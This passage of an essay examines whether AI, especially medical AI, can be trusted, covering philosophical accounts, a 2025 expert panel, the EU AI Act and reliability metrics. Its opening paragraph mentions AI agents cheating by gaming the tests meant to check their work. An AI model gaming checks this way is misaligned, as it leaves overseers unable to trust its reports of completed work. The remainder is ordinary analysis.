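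The debate can also be applied to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, though Durán and Pozzi do not do so. Such agents sometimes cheat, for instance by gaming the tests that are supposed to check their work. "Malfunction" is a poor word for this, because breaking the rules to get a task marked as complete may take considerable skill. Yet cheating alone does not make an agent morally responsible. On the normative account, it would also have to understand what people expect of it and be free to act on that understanding. Cheating is not proof of either, since an agent might cheat only because its training rewarded whatever looked like success. Ryan's argument does not settle the question for AI agents, because he limited it to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks.

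### Trust as reliance without checking

Andrea Ferrario, who later worked with Durán on complementarity, defended a different reply with Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò in 2020 and 2021. They accept that AI systems have neither goodwill nor obligations, but deny the first premise, that trust requires them. They define simple trust as a willingness to rely on something without continuing to monitor it.

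A physician who starts to use a system that recommends treatments might at first compare each recommendation with her own judgement and note how the patients do. At this stage she merely relies on the system. After enough good results, she considers it reliable and stops looking for further evidence. Once she is ready to follow its recommendations without checking them, she has simple trust. Simple trust is a property of the physician, so the system need not have changed. If she also believes that the system is trustworthy, she has what Ferrario, Loi and Viganò call paradigmatic trust, the most complete form.

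Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should need constant monitoring when trust does not. People rely on many things without checking them, such as the stairs in their own house. Similarly, in Annette Baier's example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks and had probably stopped wondering whether he would be punctual, but he would not have betrayed them by staying in bed. Monitoring is also compatible with trust. A surgeon may trust a trainee and still watch her first operation, because the patient's safety requires it.

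Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, defends a similar but more modest idea. A climber who trusts her rope puts worries about its reliability out of her mind, and most of us treat an online calendar the same way. Nguyen describes this as another distinct form of trust, alongside the kind we direct at agents. If so, the sceptics are right about trust directed at agents, and wrong only if they mean to rule out both forms.

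That is probably the best way to understand simple trust too. The concept captures an important difference, since a physician who has stopped checking the system's advice is more exposed to its errors than one who still checks. If her hospital began to treat patients unlike those in the system's earlier cases, she might not notice that the advice had become worse. But simple trust does not include the expectation that the trustee ought to act in a certain way, and Durán and Pozzi introduced the extra factor to explain that expectation.

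Durán and Pozzi also consider Nickel's and Sutrop's accounts, which bring in the people behind the system, and find difficulties there too. They conclude that the sceptics have convincing arguments, which anyone who defends trust in AI must answer, and that the replies have merit but leave some issues unresolved. So whether trust in AI is possible remains open.

### A different concept of trust for machines

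The sceptics' first premise comes largely from work on trust between people. Freiman (2022) notes in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’* that the sceptics often support their objection with decades of conceptual analysis by scholars of trust. One can accept that analysis and still doubt that it applies to AI.

Zanotti and colleagues take this view in *Keep trusting!*, a reply that Durán and Pozzi do not discuss. They distinguish trust in AI from trust between people, but argue that both start from reliability, require something more, and give a vulnerable person further assurance. Someone who climbs an old ladder while a colleague holds it depends on her grip, but he is also assured by her obligation not to let go on purpose. With AI, the assurance comes from features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. Fairness matters, for example, because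 a skin-cancer detector with an excellent average record may still do worse on dark skin.

This reply denies that the first premise holds for every kind of trust, and so avoids the charge of a category mistake. Respect for autonomy supports it better than the skin-cancer example does. An accurate system might still leave a patient no say in his treatment, whereas a detector that often fails on dark skin is already unreliable for those patients. But the detector still differs from the colleague at the ladder, who has an obligation and would wrong the climber by breaking it. The obligation to make the detector fair belongs to its makers. A sceptic could therefore agree with Zanotti and colleagues about every feature a good system should have, and still describe it as a reliable system made by responsible people. Zanotti and colleagues have given a reason to use the word "trust" more widely,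 but have not shown that AI meets the extra requirement in Durán and Pozzi's sense.

Viehoff asks which concept of trust it would be best to have. This turns the first premise into a proposal about how to use a word, which can be judged by its effects. Viehoff argues that if everyone understood and used the same concept, neither the narrow one, which covers only agents, nor a wider one would be clearly better. In practice, though, the narrow concept has a drawback that its defenders overlook. If machines are not the kind of thing we can trust, we cannot distrust them either, only decline to rely on them.

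That may be too little when a large company imposes a system that outsiders cannot understand. Kathryn, who lost treatment because of her opioid risk score, had no chance to decline. Viehoff thinks the language of distrust, with the anger and resentment it can carry, may help people in such a position keep their distance from a technology and pressure its designers. Viehoff grants that this depends partly on how people would use the word, and that an attitude may be useful without being fitting.

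The narrow concept leaves Kathryn more ways to object than this suggests. She can call the score inaccurate, demand that someone check it, and distrust the company that keeps the formula secret. She cannot accuse the formula itself of wronging her, but she probably loses little by that. If she directed her resentment at the score, the people who designed it and chose to use it might find it easier to avoid her complaint.

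## Responsibility and the policy goal of trustworthy AI

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson expects makers of AI to exploit such misdirected blame. In her 2018 essay *No One Should Trust AI*, she argues that people cannot trust AI, because trust holds only between peers, and that they should not try to. Durán and Pozzi quote her warning that "malicious actors will attempt to evade liability" by pointing to a system's autonomy or consciousness. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt parody one such excuse: "we built it, sure, but then it learned stuff".

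Durán and Pozzi describe the danger as a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and nobody can properly be held to account. Bryson's malicious makers, however, are responsible and merely escape blame. A court can prevent that by rejecting their excuse, but a genuine gap is harder to close. Andreas Matthias, whom Ryan cites, argued in 2004 that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to take responsibility for what it does. If he is right, the gap exists whether or not anyone trusts the machine.

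In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) suspects that organisation matters more than trust here, because so many people design, install and maintain a medical system. He adds that accountability can support trust as well as replace it. A passenger may feel calm getting into a driverless car partly because the manufacturer would be held accountable for a crash.

The physicians Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt (2019) worry that when an AI system is more accurate than a physician, people who confuse this accuracy with trustworthiness will come to undervalue the physician's motives and character. They write that "promulgating trust in AI could erode a deeper, moral sense of trust". Durán and Pozzi cite no study that tests this prediction about patients. The prediction also seems to overestimate the effect of calling AI "trustworthy". Patients who learn that a machine misses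 fewer tumours than their physician may think less of the physician's judgement even if everyone carefully calls the machine reliable.

### Trusting people through a system

Nickel thinks a physician can trust AI in more than a figurative sense, though he does not claim that machines have obligations. On his account, she trusts a system when she gives it discretionary authority, which means letting it answer a particular question that she would otherwise have left to her own judgement. This counts as trust only if she does it because she predicts that the system will answer well and also thinks that it ought to.

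Durán and Pozzi illustrate this with a system that estimates how likely patients are to need intensive care after surgery. (Nickel's own examples concern patients who may have to return to hospital after discharge.) Suppose a physician used to decide whether to reserve intensive care beds for patients based on their charts and her own observations. Now she accepts the system's estimate of 4 per cent for one patient and sends him to an ordinary ward. She has given the system authority to estimate the risk, but not to decide whether to operate. She expects a good estimate partly because of the system's record. She also thinks it ought to give one, because its makers sold it to the hospital for that purpose.

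If the patient collapses on the ward, this second expectation may give her grounds for complaint. Nickel calls the system "the object, but not the bearer" of a moral obligation. The people who built and installed the system owe it to her to make sure it does its job without undercutting values such as fairness and well-being. She may blame them if they never tested it on patients of his age. But if they tested it properly and he was one of the four in a hundred, she has no complaint against them.

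Nickel's account also explains why marketing matters, since he holds that those who invite trust take on an obligation to the people who accept the invitation. He quotes Keng Siau and Weiyu Wang, who advise other practitioners that presenting an AI as a humanoid or a loyal pet will help people to trust it at first. Bryson might see the loyal pet as a future scapegoat. She and Nickel could both be right, since makers can try to avoid an obligation they have.

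Nickel judges whether such trust is sound by asking which question the physician hands over, whether there are good reasons to do so, whether she has access to those reasons, and whether the system's authority stays within proper limits. The intensive care system might pass the first two tests and fail the others. If managers quietly used its estimates to compare physicians' costs, she would be trusting a system with a purpose she did not know about and might reject. If she accepted an estimate of 4 per cent for a patient who looked gravely ill, she would be showing automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when one's own judgement should prompt doubt.

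Durán and Pozzi object that this account leaves it unclear where trust lies. If the makers are responsible when things go wrong, the physician seems to trust them and not the system. Nickel himself recognises the difficulty, since the physician accepts the system's estimate, not an engineer's, and has probably never met the engineers. He answers that she trusts them through the system, somewhat as a listener forms a judgement of a composer through the music. He adds that people can trust strangers. For example, someone in quarantine may come to trust whoever delivers parcels to the building, without knowing whether it is one person or several.

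The objection is fair but only slightly weakens Nickel's account. In Durán and Pozzi's own terms, the physician relies on the system and trusts its makers, which is a clear arrangement. Nickel has not shown that the system itself can meet the extra requirement of trust, but he deliberately leaves open whether trust in AI is anything more than trust in people.

In *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, Sutrop (2019) takes the simpler view that talk of trust in AI is really about the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Durán and Pozzi argue against both her and Nickel that engineers cannot always foresee what a learning system will do. A patient may feel betrayed by a misdiagnosis that nobody could have predicted.

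This shows that some harm involves no betrayal, but someone may still be responsible for that harm. Makers can foresee that a system will make errors, even if they cannot foresee each one. They can test the system, watch its results and stop it from learning further once physicians start to use it. Ryan thinks that if car manufacturers could blame crashes on the car's own decisions, they would probably compromise safety to release cars sooner. Sutrop also holds the people who deploy and use AI responsible. If a hospital keeps using a system after its physicians have reported errors, it cannot excuse itself by saying that the engineers did not foresee them.

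A better objection is that patients can rarely choose whose software their hospital runs, whereas someone who distrusts a delivery firm can often order elsewhere. *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* accepts that trust in AI is a metaphor for trust in people, but warns that patients must then trust programmers whom they will almost certainly never meet.

### The 2025 expert panel

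Nickel's idea also influenced a panel of 18 experts from fields including computer science, medicine and philosophy. Starke, Gille and colleagues describe the panel's work in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025). At a three-day workshop in Lausanne in September 2022, the experts agreed on a framework and five cases. Small groups then wrote up the cases, and the whole panel compared them and commented on the findings in writing. The cases were software for reading chest X-rays, predicting circulatory failure in intensive care, tracking disease outbreaks, letting stroke patients move a robotic hand brace with brain signals, and allocating extra care.

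The panel defined trust in health care AI as "giving discretionary power to an AI system" for a specific task. Such power can be very limited. The X-ray software, for example, reports on images without a radiologist only when it classifies them as normal, and passes the rest on. In a test on about 10,000 Finnish X-rays, it caught 99.8 per cent of the abnormal images but recognised only 36.4 per cent of the normal ones, so it left most of the normal images for radiologists to read.

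The panel cites Nickel for its definition, but the definition only partly matches his account. On his account, a physician who hands a question to a system merely because she has no better option does not trust it, since she may not expect it to answer well. The panel's short definition would count her as trusting it. The panel adds that people who trust anticipate a benefit and are vulnerable to betrayal, which partly closes the gap. But it does not explain whether the system or its makers would betray them, and it asks regulators to clarify who is legally responsible for errors.

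The consensus is also weaker evidence than it seems. The organisers invited people who had worked on trust in AI or had answered a call for papers on it, and Starke and colleagues concede that this favoured those who find the concept useful. Of the 18 experts, 16 were based in Europe, and the panel included no patients, nurses or hospital administrators. Several members, including Andrea Ferrario and Karin Jongsma, had already published defences of trust in medical AI. The panel's agreement suggests that discretionary authority is useful to people who already want a concept of trust in AI, but it gives sceptics no new reason to adopt one.

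One of the panel's recommendations should still appeal to sceptics. The panel advises institutions to use AI in a trustworthy way instead of trying to increase trust, because marketing can increase trust without making anything more trustworthy.

### The European guidelines and the AI Act

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, defining trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Ryan points out that the group wanted people to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, objected that "machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy".

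Sutrop complains that the guidelines do not explain what trust is or distinguish it from reliance, and that they leave it unclear what should happen when values conflict. To check whether a melanoma detector works equally well for everyone, for example, a hospital may have to collect personal information that patients would prefer to keep private.

The EU AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its purposes in its first article, but does not include "trustworthy" in its definitions. The preamble recalls the group's seven requirements as non-binding principles. The binding rules are more concrete. For example, providers of high-risk systems must state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use and design the system so that people can oversee it.

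The Act applies in stages. Its bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, have applied since 2 February 2025. Under the original timetable, most rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

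Durán and Pozzi mention the guidelines but do not sort the seven requirements by their two-part definition of trust. The following test is one way to do so. Suppose that all of a system's outputs were correct. If a requirement would then lose its point, it supports reliance. If it would still matter, it places a further duty on people. Most of the requirements do both:

| Requirement | Role | Reason |
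|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Both | Physicians can catch errors, and patients keep a say in their treatment |
| Technical robustness and safety | Reliance | Tests and safeguards reduce wrong outputs |
| Privacy and data governance | Both | Good data improve the outputs, but patients' records deserve protection anyway |
| Transparency | Both | Documentation helps others check the system, and people should know when they are dealing with AI |
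| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Both | A detector should work on every skin colour, and disabled people should be able to use it |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Duties | Even a perfect system uses energy and may cost people their jobs |
| Accountability | Both | Audits reveal errors, and someone must answer for the misuse of correct outputs |

Only one of the seven requirements falls wholly under reliance, so a regulator who considered only reliability would overlook much of what the list covers. But people can meet all seven, so none of them requires an AI system to have goodwill or bear moral responsibility. Sceptics about trust in AI can therefore accept every requirement and object only to the list's title.

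### Whether to keep the term

Policymakers could keep the title "trustworthy AI", which would be consistent with Zanotti and colleagues' defence of trust in AI in *Keep Trusting*. The title is familiar and broad enough to cover both reliability and duties, but people mean different things by it. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of a discussion among heads of institutes at George Washington University, distinguishes four views, on which trust is a matter of measurement, of agency and a social contract, of power, or of everyday checking. On the first view, a good accuracy figure might settle the dispute over the opioid risk scores. Someone who thinks in terms of power would still ask why a company may keep a formula secret when it can lead to patients losing their treatment. Legislators can accept this vagueness in a statement of purpose, but not in a duty that a court has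 to enforce.

Johann Laux and colleagues say that the emphasis on trustworthiness serves to "induce people to place trust in AI" so that they will use it more. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues quote this claim in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*. They accept that trust can extend by analogy to AI as part of a network of people, but conclude that new rules should address problems of reliability and not try to enhance trust.

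Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop the term, and would put more effort into making organisations trustworthy. He says that the new name places the burden of responsibility on those who develop, deploy and use the technology. It would at least remove the suggestion that the machine can take the blame, but changing the name would not establish who is responsible. People call bridges reliable and still need laws to determine who pays when one collapses. Reliability is also only part of what the seven requirements cover.

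Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that developing morally trustworthy AI is unethical because it promotes trust in something that cannot be trustworthy. They also argue that it is unnecessary, and that people instead need calibration, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. They cite findings that showing people reliability scores improves calibration, and give the F1 score as an example of such a score.

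Suppose a detector examines 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have melanoma. It finds 40 of them and raises 20 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent. Its recall, the share of melanomas that it finds, is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

The F1 score is more informative than the detector's accuracy of 97 per cent, which is high largely because many of the patients are healthy. But the F1 score gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a needless biopsy, so physicians should also see precision and recall separately.

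Many clinicians would probably want more than scores. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a survey in which 79 per cent of respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while 47 per cent agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. The study takes this gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency, but answers to two different questions cannot show that. The survey also does not show that explanations help clinicians calibrate their trust, since explanations might lead them to rely on bad systems too.

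Of these proposals, communicating reliability would probably make the most practical difference, and the AI Act already requires some of it. However, communicating reliability cannot replace the duties. A reliability score might have made Kathryn's physician more sceptical of her opioid risk score, but Kathryn would still have needed someone obliged to correct the risk score.

### Reliability first

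A regulator who followed Durán and Pozzi's advice to settle reliability before moral trust would ask the makers of a melanoma detector for all three types of reliability indicator. The makers would have to test it on patients like those it will serve, show that its balance of missed cases and false alarms meets dermatologists' standards, and give independent researchers enough access to repeat the tests. The regulator would also need the power to withdraw approval if hospitals began to use new cameras or treat different patients.

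This is good advice, but it does not tell a regulator what the system should be reliable at. One of the panel's cases is Optum software that American hospitals used to help manage the care of more than 200 million patients. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a measure of need. A 2019 study in *Science* found that it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Perfect predictions of cost would not have solved the problem, because the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs. A regulator has to ask whether a system's target is fair before she can decide what counts as a correct output.

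Responsibility for a medical AI system has to be settled before it harms anyone. Evidence of reliability accumulates over years of use, but the first patient harmed needs someone to answer for it. The law could hold the makers responsible for claims they never tested, and the hospital responsible for using the system on patients the system was not built for.

A regulator's work also depends on institutional trust, which Durán and Pozzi leave aside. Most patients cannot assess reliability indicators for themselves. They see a certificate, and whether it gives them good reason to rely on the system depends on the trustworthiness of the regulator that issued it.
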